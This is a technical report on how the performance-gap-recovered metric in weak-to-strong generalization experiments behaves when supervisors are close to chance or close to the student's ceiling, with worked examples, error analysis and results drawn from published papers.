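# How the performance-gap-recovered metric fails with very weak and very strong supervisors

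## The three accuracies behind performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score for experiments in which a weaker machine-learning model teaches a stronger one. The weaker model labels a set of examples, and the stronger model trains on those labels. PGR measures how far the stronger model has moved from its teacher's accuracy towards the accuracy it reaches when it trains on correct labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI defined the score in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), and later work on the same problem has largely kept their definition.

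The experiment stands in for a problem that researchers cannot yet study directly. Developers train today's language models partly by having people rate answers and reinforcing the ones they rate highly. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but they probably can't if a future model writes a million lines of intricate code. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's post announcing the paper, describes people in that position as "weak supervisors" of a more capable model. Burns and colleagues replaced the human with a small model and the superhuman system with a larger one. They used ordinary benchmark tasks, where the right answers are already known, so the larger model's answers are easy to check.

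The larger model may not beat its teacher, because training pushes it to reproduce the labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data it would become a perfect imitator. But a large pretrained model (one that has already learned from a huge body of text or images) may represent the task well before it is trained on it, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. How much the larger model improves on its teacher has to be measured in each case, usually with PGR.

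### How the experiment runs

Suppose the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The dataset has a true label, yes or no, for every item. Burns and colleagues use the following procedure for language tasks of this kind.

1. Researchers split the training data in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, using the true labels. (To fine-tune a model is to train it further on one task.) This small model is the supervisor.
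2. The supervisor labels the second half, which it has not seen. Its labels are probabilities, such as 0.7 for "yes", and some of them favour the wrong answer.
3. Researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on the second half with the supervisor's labels. The result is the student.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on true labels. This copy serves as the ceiling.
5. All three models then answer the same test questions, and researchers score them against the true labels.

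Items that share a question or a passage go into the same half of the data, so the supervisor never labels a near-copy of something it trained on. On the language tasks, the student's training stops according to its accuracy on held-out labels from the supervisor. Stopping at the best accuracy on true labels would be cheating, because the student is supposed to have no access to them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked results against true labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

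The fourth step needs true labels for the task, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment imitates. PGR can help researchers choose a training method in today's experiments, but they couldn't compute it for a system whose answers people can't check.

Burns and colleagues also list two ways in which the imitation is imperfect, either of which could make today's scores too optimistic. Future models may be very good at predicting what humans would say, including their errors, whereas today's large models haven't been specifically trained to predict what small models would say. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks like those in the benchmarks, which may make their knowledge unusually easy to draw out.

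### The definitions

Three measured accuracies go into the score.

- **Supervisor accuracy (W)** is the test accuracy of the weaker model that supplies the training labels.
- **Student accuracy (S)** is the test accuracy of the stronger model after training on the supervisor's labels.
- **Ceiling accuracy (C)** is the test accuracy of the same stronger model after training on true labels.

Burns and colleagues use the names weak performance, weak-to-strong performance and strong ceiling performance for the same three quantities. The gap (D) is C − W, and the absolute gain is S − W, in percentage points. PGR is the second divided by the first:

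PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

In an invented example, the supervisor's accuracy is 60 per cent, the student's is 75 and the ceiling is 90. The student has gained 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. Some papers would print this as 50 per cent, but this report writes PGR as a fraction to avoid confusion with the accuracies.

A PGR of 1 means that the student matches the ceiling, so training on the supervisor's flawed labels worked as well as training on true ones. A PGR of 0 means that the student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor, but it may not be imitating the supervisor, because two models can both score 60 per cent while failing on different questions. Detecting imitation requires measuring how often the two models give the same answer, which Burns and colleagues did separately.

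PGR is negative when the student ends up less accurate than its supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to supervise the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. One training method, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, left the student at 62.22 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.91 for the supervisor and 89.91 for the ceiling. The student finished 2.69 points below its supervisor, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 25 points, so PGR was about −0.11.

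A value above 1 means that the student beat the ceiling. With W at 60 and C at 90, for example, a student at 93 has a PGR of 1.1. This is possible because C is the result of a particular training run with a particular recipe. Burns and colleagues describe C as intuitively "everything the strong model knows", but that is an interpretation, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. A student could score above C through luck in the test questions or because its recipe is better than the ceiling's. Burns and colleagues met the second possibility when they gave their students an extra round of training on unlabelled text from the task. The extra round also helped models trained on true labels, so they gave it to the ceiling models as well and computed PGR against the adjusted ceiling. If they had kept the old ceiling, they would have credited the supervisor's labels with an improvement that came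 from the extra training.

These readings all assume that C is above W. If it is not, the ordinary meaning of the ratio is gone.

### Chance level and sampling error

An accuracy has to be compared with the score from guessing, which is 50 per cent on a two-way task with equal numbers of each answer. Burns and colleagues balanced all 22 of their language datasets to meet this condition. They turned multiple-choice questions into separate yes/no items, with as many correct as incorrect candidate answers for each question. Where one class still made up more than 55 per cent of a dataset, they dropped items at random until the classes were even. Without this balancing, a model could score 70 per cent by always giving the more common answer on a dataset where that answer is correct for 70 per cent of items.

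In their chess task, the model reads the moves that lead up to a puzzle and must write out the best next move. It has no short list of options to choose from, so random text would score close to zero. A supervisor with 55 per cent accuracy would therefore be far above chance at chess, but on the language tasks it is barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The formula for PGR contains no term for chance, so it treats the two supervisors alike.

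The measured accuracies are also only estimates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests thinking of test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that could have been asked. Another sample would have given a somewhat different accuracy. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of that random error, and for questions marked right or wrong it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

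where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n the number of questions. In one of Miller's illustrations a model scores 65.5 per cent on 5,000 questions, which gives an SE of 0.7 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here about 1.3 points. Smaller tests are much less precise. If the invented case above rested on 1,000 questions, the standard errors would be about 1.5 points for the supervisor at 60 per cent, 1.4 for the student and 0.9 for the ceiling. The error is largest at 50 per cent and shrinks towards either end of the scale.

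The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping raised the SE from 0.44 to 1.34. Weak-to-strong datasets can have the same problem, since turning one multiple-choice question into several yes/no items creates groups of related items. Using the raw number of items in the formula may then make the error bar too short. The formula also leaves out the variation from retraining the same model with a different random seed.

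### Why researchers wanted a ratio

Absolute gains are hard to compare across tasks, because five points can be most of the available improvement on one task and a small part of it on another. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, accuracy starts from 50 per cent on the language tasks and from about zero on chess. In their third setting, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, the accuracies they plot lie mostly between 60 and 72 per cent even with true labels. Performance gap recovered divides each gain by the gap between supervisor and ceiling on that task, so 0 always means matching the supervisor and 1 means matching the ceiling.

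The table shows this with published results. The first three rows are language tasks from Lang and colleagues, who used plain fine-tuning to train Qwen-14B on GPT-2's labels. The last two rows come from an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs from ImageNet. The students were simple classifiers built on two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, both pretrained without any labels.

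| Task | W (%) | S (%) | C (%) | Gap D (points) | Absolute gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 64.70 | 77.90 | 93.40 | 28.70 | 13.20 | 0.46 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 67.17 | 71.99 | 89.72 | 22.55 | 4.82 | 0.21 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 64.91 | 65.89 | 89.91 | 25.00 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 student | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
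| ImageNet, ViT-B/8 student | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 18.3 | 7.6 | 0.42 |

The CosmosQA student gained more points than the ResNet-50 student, but it closed about a fifth of its gap, while the ResNet-50 student closed more than half of a much narrower one. This difference matters to someone asking how much of a model's ability the weak labels brought out, and it can't be seen from the raw gains.

The ratio can also hide which student is more accurate. The two image students learned from the same supervisor, and the ViT-B/8 student is more accurate by 3.5 points. Its PGR is lower, 0.42 against 0.58, because its ceiling is 11 points higher. PGR was never meant to identify the best classifier, but a reader who sees only the two ratios could easily choose the less accurate student.

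A single number is also a convenient target. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents invent training methods and used PGR to measure their success. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning. The team then compared PGR across chat, mathematics and coding tasks, all of them binary. They had chosen their pair of models partly because the gap between them was substantial and partly because the weaker one did better than random guessing. Anthropic's plainer account of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), also gives these reasons. Those two conditions exclude very weak and very strong supervisors, for which PGR becomes hard to use.

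### The two extremes

Suppose the ceiling is 90 per cent on a balanced two-way task, and only the supervisor changes. An error of one point in S shifts PGR by 1/D, where D is the gap between W and C in points. With a supervisor at 60 per cent, the gap is 30 points and the error shifts PGR by about 0.03. With a near-peer supervisor (one whose accuracy is close to the student's ceiling) at 88 per cent, the gap is 2 points and the same error shifts PGR by 0.5. Errors in W and C make this worse because they also change the denominator. When W equals C, the denominator is zero and PGR is undefined.

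When a supervisor is near chance, barely more accurate than guessing, the gap is wide. At 51 per cent it is 39 points, almost the largest possible with this ceiling unless the supervisor does worse than chance. A one-point error in S then shifts PGR by less than 0.03. PGR is stable here but hard to interpret, because labels that are right 51 per cent of the time carry very little information about the task. A student that does well after training on them may owe most of its accuracy to what the model could already do.

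This holds only if the ceiling is high. If the supervisor is at 51 per cent and the ceiling is at 53, the gap is again 2 points, and PGR is as unstable as it was for the supervisor at 88 per cent.

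## When the supervisor is close to the student's ceiling

When the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is narrow, the effect of a measurement error on PGR depends on which accuracy was mismeasured and how well the student did.

### How an error in each accuracy moves the ratio

The derivative of the formula with respect to each accuracy gives the change in PGR per point of error in that accuracy, as long as the error is small compared with the gap D.

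- S appears only in the numerator, so an error of one point moves PGR by 1/D.
- C appears only in the denominator. Its derivative is −(S − W)/D², which equals −PGR/D.
- W appears in both. Its derivative is −(C − S)/D², which equals −(1 − PGR)/D.

When PGR is between 0 and 1, an error in S changes it more than an equal error in W or C. An error in C matters nearly as much when the student has almost closed the gap, and very little when the student has barely improved on its supervisor. The reverse is true for an error in W. At a PGR of 0.5, an error in W or C has half the effect of an equal error in S.

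If the test happens to contain easy questions and all three models score a point higher, the three effects on PGR cancel and it doesn't change. Only errors that the models don't share distort PGR, so a formula for its variance has to account for the errors they share.

The table takes a ceiling of 90 per cent and moves the supervisor towards it.

| Supervisor accuracy W (%) | Gap D (points) | Change in PGR if S is one point too high | Change in PGR if C or W is one point too high, at a PGR of 0.5 |
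|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 38 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 75 | 15 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 85 | 5 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 88 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

Raising the supervisor's score from 85 to 88 multiplies the error in performance gap recovered by two and a half, while raising it from 52 to 60 makes almost no difference.

In a text classification experiment in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a student with a ceiling of 89.8 per cent learned from a single small supervisor. It reached an accuracy of 77.5 ± 0.9 per cent and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. These figures imply a gap of about 21 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, and dividing the 0.9-point spread in accuracy by 21 gives about 0.042, the reported spread in PGR. With a supervisor only 2 points below the ceiling, the same spread in accuracy would have meant a spread of 0.45 in PGR.

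The last column understates the problem at the bottom of the table, because a one-point error is not small relative to a 2-point gap. Suppose W is 88, S is 89 and C is 90, so PGR is 0.5. If C is instead measured as 91, PGR drops to 0.33. If C is measured as 89, PGR is 1. PGR is 5 when C is 88.2 and −5 when C is 87.8. Only the measured ceiling differs between these cases, and a test of a thousand questions could easily produce errors of this size.

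### When the supervisor beats the ceiling

When W is above C, the denominator is negative, so better students get lower PGRs. A student that beats both its supervisor and its ceiling gets a negative PGR, while one that does worse than both gets a PGR above 1.

This happened in an experiment in Guo and Yang's *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024). To reduce the harm from wrong labels, they asked the supervisor each question several times, reordering the answer options or changing the wording. An answer that stayed the same was more likely to be right. One of their methods discards the questions on which the supervisor's answers vary most, and the other gives less weight to answers that rarely recur. They tested both on four pairs of language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

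In one pair, Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. The supervisor scored 89.4 per cent both on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and on a set of everyday moral judgements from the ETHICS benchmark. The ceiling was 89.1 on HellaSwag and 86.5 on the moral judgements. Guo and Yang left PGR blank for both tasks and called it "invalid" where the supervisor beats the ceiling. The formula's result can still be calculated from the accuracies they reported.

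| Labels used to train the student | HellaSwag S (%) | Formula's result | ETHICS S (%) | Formula's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the supervisor's labels | 86.6 | 9.3 | 66.9 | 7.8 |
| Filtered labels | 90.0 | −2.0 | 85.9 | 1.2 |
| Reweighted labels | 89.9 | −1.7 | 84.1 | 1.8 |

On HellaSwag, the formula gives the worst student the highest score and the best student the lowest. On ETHICS, every student did worse than both reference models, yet the formula scores all of them above 1. These scores are misleading, so leaving the cells blank was right.

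The sign of the measured gap is a poor rule for deciding when to do so, though. The HellaSwag test had 5,000 questions, so each accuracy near 89 per cent has a standard error of about 0.4 points, more than the 0.3 points separating the two models. A different sample of questions might have put the ceiling slightly ahead. Guo and Yang would then have had a value to report, but it would have been no more informative than the blank.

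Retraining also adds variation. Mistral-7B was trained twice on 5,000 HellaSwag examples with true labels, once as the supervisor in this pair and once to measure its ceiling as the student in another pair. The two runs used the same recipe but different examples, and the model scored 89.4 and 90.2 per cent respectively. That difference of 0.8 points is larger than the gap between supervisor and ceiling that PGR would have had to divide by here.

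A "strong" model can have a lower ceiling than its supervisor because researchers usually pick the stronger model by size or general reputation, and neither guarantees a lead on a particular task. When trained on true labels, the supervisor Mistral-7B beat Llama3-8B on both HellaSwag and ETHICS, so it was probably the better model on these tasks. Burns and colleagues also mention datasets with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones even when trained on true labels.

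*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a more extreme, theoretical case, in which a strong model starts from random weights and has to find one informative direction in very high-dimensional data. Training on true labels fails because noise overwhelms the model's faint initial signal, so a weak supervisor that already has some correlation with the right direction outperforms the strong model. The example is artificial, since the students in these experiments are normally pretrained, but it shows that the ceiling depends on how a model was trained as well as on its size.

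### Tasks that are too hard for every model

A supervisor can be near the ceiling because the ceiling is low. Guo and Yang tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and asked them to write the numerical answer before explaining it. The ceilings were only 7.4 per cent for Llama2-13B and 12.6 per cent for both Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The supervisors scored 5.8 per cent (Llama2-7B) and 11.6 per cent (Mistral-7B).

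With Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B, the gap was one point, or about 13 of the 1,319 test questions. The students scored between 9.2 and 12.4 per cent depending on the training method, which gave PGRs from −2.432 to 0.847. Standard errors are smaller when accuracy is this close to zero, but those for W and C are still about 0.9 points each, almost as large as the gap.

There may be no gap in this case. Mistral-7B reached 12.6 per cent when it served as a ceiling, the same as Llama3-8B. It may have scored one point lower as a supervisor only because of which half of the training problems it was trained on.

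The other narrow gap on GSM8K was 1.6 points, between Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. Training on all of the supervisor's labels gave about five more correct answers out of 1,319, but this produced a PGR of 0.239, which looks like a modest success.

Large negative values are just as easy to misread. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B finished 2.4 points below its Mistral supervisor, for a PGR of −2.432. On ETHICS, it finished 18.5 points below its Llama2-7B supervisor, for a PGR of −2.443. The two PGRs are nearly identical, but the ETHICS run went badly wrong, while the GSM8K result is a small shortfall divided by a tiny gap between the supervisor and the student's ceiling.

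Making a task easier for the models can narrow the gap between the supervisor and the student's ceiling. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, compared two ways of answering GSM8K problems. When the models gave only a final answer, the supervisor scored 14.6 per cent and the student's ceiling was 30.93 per cent. When they reasoned step by step, the scores rose to 74.8 and 80.36, and the gap shrank from about 16 points to less than 6. Researchers who drop saturated tasks before averaging should therefore look at the gap itself, because the ceiling alone is an unreliable guide to its size.

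### Values above 1

Burns and colleagues expected that the student's performance would "typically" fall between its supervisor's and its ceiling. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper that defines PGR with prediction error instead of accuracy, also says the ratio usually lies between 0 and 1. But Shi and colleagues reported values well above 1 in three of their four main settings.

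Shi and colleagues train the strong model in two stages. In the first, the supervisor answers each training question ten times, and the strong model trains only on the questions where those answers agree often enough. This filtering tends to remove the hard questions, so in the second stage the newly trained model answers the discarded ones. Shi and colleagues keep the answers it gives consistently, add them to the first set and train the original strong model again on the combined data.

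The table gives the two-stage method's best result in each setting. The supervisors were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Deepseek 7B Chat. MATH is a harder set of maths problems than GSM8K. Shi and colleagues also tried an experimental third round, but only with the Deepseek models. It raised PGR further, to 0.931 on GSM8K and 1.341 on MATH.

| Student and task | W (%) | S (%) | C (%) | Gap D (points) | PGR | Student's lead over the ceiling (questions) |
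|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.80 | 81.50 | 80.36 | 5.56 | 1.205 | 15 of 1,319 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 9.4 | 1.213 | 10 of 500 |
| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 11.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 8.2 | 1.268 | 11 of 500 |
| Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | 48.36 | 72.94 | 75.66 | 27.30 | 0.900 | −36 of 1,319 |

PGR exceeds 1 by (S − C)/D, the student's lead over the ceiling divided by the gap. On GSM8K, the Llama student led by 1.14 points and the gap was 5.56 points, so PGR was 1.205. With the Deepseek models' gap of 27.3 points, the same lead would have given a PGR of 1.04.

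These leads are about as large as the sampling error. The standard error of the ceiling is 1.1 points on GSM8K with Llama, and about 2 points on MATH with either model. The students in the table are also the best of many. Shi and colleagues trained 24 versions of the Llama student for GSM8K, with different thresholds for answer consistency, and the headline figure comes from the version that scored highest on the test. Choosing the highest of 24 noisy scores tends to select one that was raised by chance.

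Of the 16 Llama students that went through the second stage on GSM8K, 10 beat the ceiling, so luck in a single student can't fully explain the result. But Shi and colleagues compared all 16 with the same ceiling score. If that score was a point too low, every student looked a point better against the ceiling than it should have. The 10 successes are weak evidence because they all depend on that one measurement. A few more training runs for the ceiling would have helped more than another dozen students.

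Shi and colleagues checked part of this. They noted that each of the 500 MATH questions is worth 0.2 points and that variation of this size could matter when the gap is small, so they retested 13 versions of the Deepseek student on a MATH test of about 5,000 questions. The number of versions with a PGR above 1 fell from 7 on the small test to 3 on the large one. The PGR of the best student from the first stage fell from 1.195 to 0.985, and the highest PGR overall fell from 1.268 to 1.110.

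They concluded that the small test was reliable enough and attributed the lower PGRs to the supervisor, which scored 9.34 per cent on the large test compared with 11.4 on the small one. The supervisor's lower score explains little of the change. For that first-stage student, replacing W alone would have lowered PGR from 1.195 only to 1.156. The rest of the drop came from the student, which lost 1.24 points, and the ceiling, which gained 0.52. As long as C is above W, PGR is above 1 exactly when S is above C, so a change in W alone cannot move PGR across 1.

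Some of the excess may still be real. The best student on the large test scored 21.3 per cent against a ceiling of 20.12. The ceiling model had trained on true labels for about 7,000 GSM8K problems or 6,000 MATH problems. Sampling error aside, its score shows that the model can do at least this well, but the same model might do better with more examples, longer training or a better selection of problems.

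In maths, labels can also vary in quality. On a yes/no task the true label is one word, but on GSM8K the student learns from a whole worked solution, and two solutions with the same correct answer may not be equally good training data. The students in the two-stage method learned partly from solutions that a strong model had written, on questions where its answers were consistent. The ceiling was trained without this second stage. If the result holds up on a larger test, the natural reading of a PGR of 1.2 is that the ceiling was too low, since the student can't have recovered 120 per cent of what the model knew.

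The choice of supervisors also narrowed the gap. Both supervisors were instruction-tuned models, which their developers had already trained extensively to answer questions, while the Deepseek student, and apparently the Llama one, started from a base model without that training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a small instruct model may outperform a much larger base model that has not yet been fine-tuned.

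### Which ceiling to use

If the ceiling C depends on the training recipe, changing the recipe changes PGR. Burns and colleagues retrained their ceilings for this reason when they added generative finetuning, the extra round of training on unlabelled text. If such a step raises the ceiling by b points, dividing by the old gap D instead of the new gap D + b overstates PGR by a factor of 1 + b/D. For a rise of 2 points, the error is 7 per cent when the old gap is 30 points and 50 per cent when it is 4.

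In a hypothetical example, the supervisor scores 66, the student scores 67 and the ceiling is 70, so PGR is 0.25. The extra step raises the student's score to 68 and the ceiling to 72. PGR is then 0.33 using the new ceiling but 0.50 using the old one, so most of the apparent improvement from 0.25 to 0.50 comes from not updating the ceiling.

Retraining the ceiling only partly fixes the problem. Suppose the extra step makes any model 2 points more accurate. The student rises to 69 and the ceiling to 72, while the supervisor stays at 66 because it hasn't had the extra step. PGR doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, although the student is still 3 points below its ceiling. If the supervisor also gets the extra step and rises to 68, PGR returns to 0.25.

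In their main version of this experiment, Burns and colleagues did not give the supervisors the extra step, and PGR rose by roughly 10–20 per cent even against the higher ceiling. When they gave the supervisors the step too, PGR still improved. The second version is better evidence that the step helped students generalise from weak labels, because some of the rise in the first could have come from a general gain in accuracy that the supervisors did not receive.

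One argument for using the same ceiling for every method is that, with W and C fixed, PGR ranks methods in the same order as student accuracy. If each method has its own ceiling, the two rankings can disagree. For example, with the supervisor at 66, a method that raises the student from 68 to 69 and the ceiling from 70 to 73 produces a better student but lowers PGR from 0.50 to 0.43. Someone choosing a model to use would want the more accurate student. A ceiling matched to each method is better for measuring how much the weak labels held the student back. Either way, readers need to know C and how the ceiling model was trained, because they can't interpret PGR without them when the gap is narrow.

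The ceiling also depends on where the true labels come from. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models, which predict which of two replies people prefer, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. On familiar data, students trained with the ANCHOR method beat the ceiling by an average of 0.11 points, which is effectively a tie. On unfamiliar data, they scored 5.45 points below a strong model trained on true labels from the new domain, but only 0.23 points below one trained on true labels from the original domain. Computing PGR with the new domain's ceiling would attribute the full 5.45-point gap to the weak labels, even though a student trained on true labels from the original domain would still fall 5.22 points short.

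## When the supervisor is close to chance

Suppose the supervisor scores 52 per cent on a balanced yes/no task, the student 71 and the ceiling 90. PGR is then (71 − 52)/(90 − 52), or 0.5. Because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is wide, sampling error in the student's accuracy has little effect on PGR. On a test of 1,000 questions, a change of one standard error in that accuracy moves PGR by only about 0.04.

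When the supervisor is close to chance, it can be badly wrong to interpret a PGR of 0.5 as meaning that the supervisor's labels were half as useful as true ones, no matter how precisely the PGR is measured.

### What the student knew before training

Suppose the strong model could already answer 75 per cent of the questions correctly from a simple prompt, before any training on the task (its zero-shot baseline, Z). Training on the supervisor's labels then lowered its accuracy by 4 points, but PGR is still 0.5 because the formula does not include Z. Without that training, PGR would have been (75 − 52)/38, or 0.61.

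The PGR for doing nothing is highest when the supervisor is worst. It would be 0.25 with a supervisor at 70 per cent accuracy and zero with one at 75 per cent.

In their chess experiment, Burns and colleagues found students that had lost accuracy in this way. They trained the supervisors on 50,000 puzzles, had them label another 50,000 for the students, and tested the resulting models on 5,000 more. Pretraining had included chess games in the same notation as the puzzles, so the models began with some skill, and larger models began with more. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and larger students did little better than smaller ones. Some students with much weaker supervisors finished below the zero-shot accuracy of a model their own size.

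Training harmed those students, although a PGR near zero makes it look as if it had no effect. The comparison involves much weaker supervisors, but they are not necessarily near chance, since random moves solve almost no puzzles. Wrong labels are also not necessarily the cause of a fall below Z. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles, and on hard puzzles those models did about as well as the zero-shot baseline or slightly worse.

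Burns and colleagues suggest that high PGRs on the language tasks may partly reflect how easily a prompt brings out what the strong model knows. On the seven tasks they checked, zero-shot accuracy was poor for most model sizes but much better for the largest. Adding five correctly labelled examples to the prompt made the largest models competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks.

In one of the best-known results from "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. A good prompt might have produced some of that improvement in accuracy without any labels.

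Counting prior knowledge towards success is defensible, because the experiment is meant to elicit that knowledge. But if a one-line prompt elicits the same knowledge, the supervisor's labels added nothing, and an experiment about weak supervision should be able to detect that.

The repair is to measure progress from the zero-shot baseline as well as from the supervisor:

Corrected ratio = (S − Z) / (C − Z)

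Hase, Bansal and colleagues introduced the formula as Supervision Gap Recovered in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They gave models easy questions with correct answers, tested them on hard questions, and compared the results with those of models that had learned from hard ones. A value of 0 means the easy examples did no better than a zero-shot prompt, and 1 means they worked as well as hard examples. On college-level science and maths questions, for example, the ratio was 0.74 with eighth-grade examples and 0.57 with third-grade ones.

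Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because, in their experiments, the untrained strong model did far better than a trained weaker model. An untrained strong model can easily outperform a near-chance supervisor too. Hase and colleagues used correct labels, so their scores don't show how well training on weak labels works, but the same formula can be used for weak labels.

The cases below are invented. Each has a ceiling of 90 per cent.

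| Case | W (%) | Z (%) | S (%) | PGR | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training harms a capable student | 52 | 75 | 71 | 0.50 | −0.27 |
| Training helps a capable student | 52 | 75 | 82 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| The student begins with no more skill than its supervisor | 52 | 52 | 71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The student only matches a better supervisor | 70 | 52 | 70 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| The student begins close to its ceiling | 52 | 88 | 89 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

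The fourth row shows why the corrected ratio can't simply replace PGR. That student has learned a good deal from its supervisor but hasn't surpassed it, and the goal of the experiment is for it to do so. A student has to beat both W and Z before anyone can claim that weak labels took it beyond its supervisor and its own starting point.

In the last row, the corrected ratio has the same weakness as PGR with a near-peer supervisor. The denominator is 2 points, so a one-point error in S would move the ratio from 0.5 to 0 or 1. If Z exceeds C, the denominator is negative and the ratio loses its ordinary meaning. Z is most likely to exceed C with the largest models, since they gain least from training over prompting. In these cases, it is safer to report the gain over the baseline, S − Z.

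Even in the first row, the correction reduces precision somewhat. The denominator falls from 38 points to 15, so a one-point error in S moves the corrected ratio by 0.07, compared with 0.03 for PGR. A one-point error in Z moves it slightly more, by 0.08, so the baseline should have as large a test as the student.

Z also depends on the prompt. For SciQ, Burns and colleagues told the model to respond with 1 if the proposed answer was correct and 0 otherwise. A model may know the science and still handle that format badly, in which case Z is too low and the measured gain from training includes learning the format. Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the best test accuracy makes Z too high, because it uses true labels that the student never had. It is probably best to fix one sensible prompt in advance and publish it.

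### Whether students differ more between runs

A supervisor with 51 per cent accuracy gets about 5,100 of 10,000 labels right and 4,900 wrong, a surplus of 200 correct labels. Coin flips would typically produce a surplus or deficit of about 100. With 1,000 labels, the expected surplus is only 20, and chance typically shifts it by about 32 in either direction, so a small training set could easily contain more wrong labels than right ones.

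A supervisor close to chance might make students differ widely from one training run to the next. A strong model that can already tell correct answers from incorrect ones may need the labels mainly to learn which output stands for "correct". If the labels are right only slightly more often than wrong, one run could learn the right assignment while another learns the reverse and scores far below chance. Suppose the supervisor is at 51 per cent and the ceiling at 90, and half the students reach 85 per cent while the other half fall to 15. Their PGRs are 0.87 and −0.92. The average is −0.03, which is far from any student's PGR, and a researcher who trained only one student would report one of the extremes.

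This is a conjecture. A search found no weak-to-strong experiments that repeated training with several random seeds at supervisor accuracies of 50 to 60 per cent.

The closest evidence comes from models trained on correct labels. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports large differences between seeds, especially on small datasets. On two of these, runs often failed, scoring about the same as always giving the more common answer. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), image models started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in how the training data was batched. For the two configurations that generalised best, most of the five seeds did well on unfamiliar images, but one or two did much worse. If results can vary this much with correct labels, they might vary more with near-chance labels, though neither experiment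 tested weak labels.

Burns and colleagues' results on language tasks count somewhat against the conjecture. Even with very weak supervisors and much larger students, the median PGR across tasks was above 0.2, and students beat their supervisors in almost every case. If students often learned the task backwards, we would expect many more negative values. But a median can hide a few very negative values, and the supervisors may not have been close enough to chance for the problem to appear.

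There is also a theoretical reason to think near-chance labels can work well. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) analyses linear classifiers on idealised data. The weak model learns from a small set of correctly labelled examples, then labels a much larger set for the strong model. As the datasets grow, the weak model's accuracy approaches 50 per cent. The strong model's accuracy either stays at chance or approaches 100 per cent, depending on how many weakly labelled examples it gets.

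The strong model in this setting can copy the weak one exactly, so an inability to reproduce the weak model's mistakes doesn't explain its success. Its features emphasise the right distinction more strongly, and with enough labels it can extract the little signal they contain. A high PGR from a near-chance supervisor can therefore be a real achievement. But the proof describes a mathematical limit and doesn't estimate how much students vary at ordinary dataset sizes.

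How well a student generalises also depends on which labels are wrong, not just how many. Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. They flipped the answers to random items in one set, to the longest items in another, and to the items the strong model was most confidently right about in a third. Students trained on these sets generalised very differently. Random mistakes are hard to learn, so a student with enough data can often learn the correct answers despite them, but it can easily copy mistakes that follow a simple rule.

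*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a related result for linear models that predict numerical values. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether it can represent the largest component of the supervisors' errors. The same student could likewise perform very differently when trained by two supervisors that are both 52 per cent accurate.

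The signal may also be concentrated in a few questions. A supervisor that is right 90 per cent of the time on a tenth of the questions and guesses on the rest has an overall accuracy of 54 per cent. If it is more confident on the questions it knows, the student can learn mostly from those labels. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5 to 20 per cent of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were only around 60 per cent accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70 to 80 per cent.

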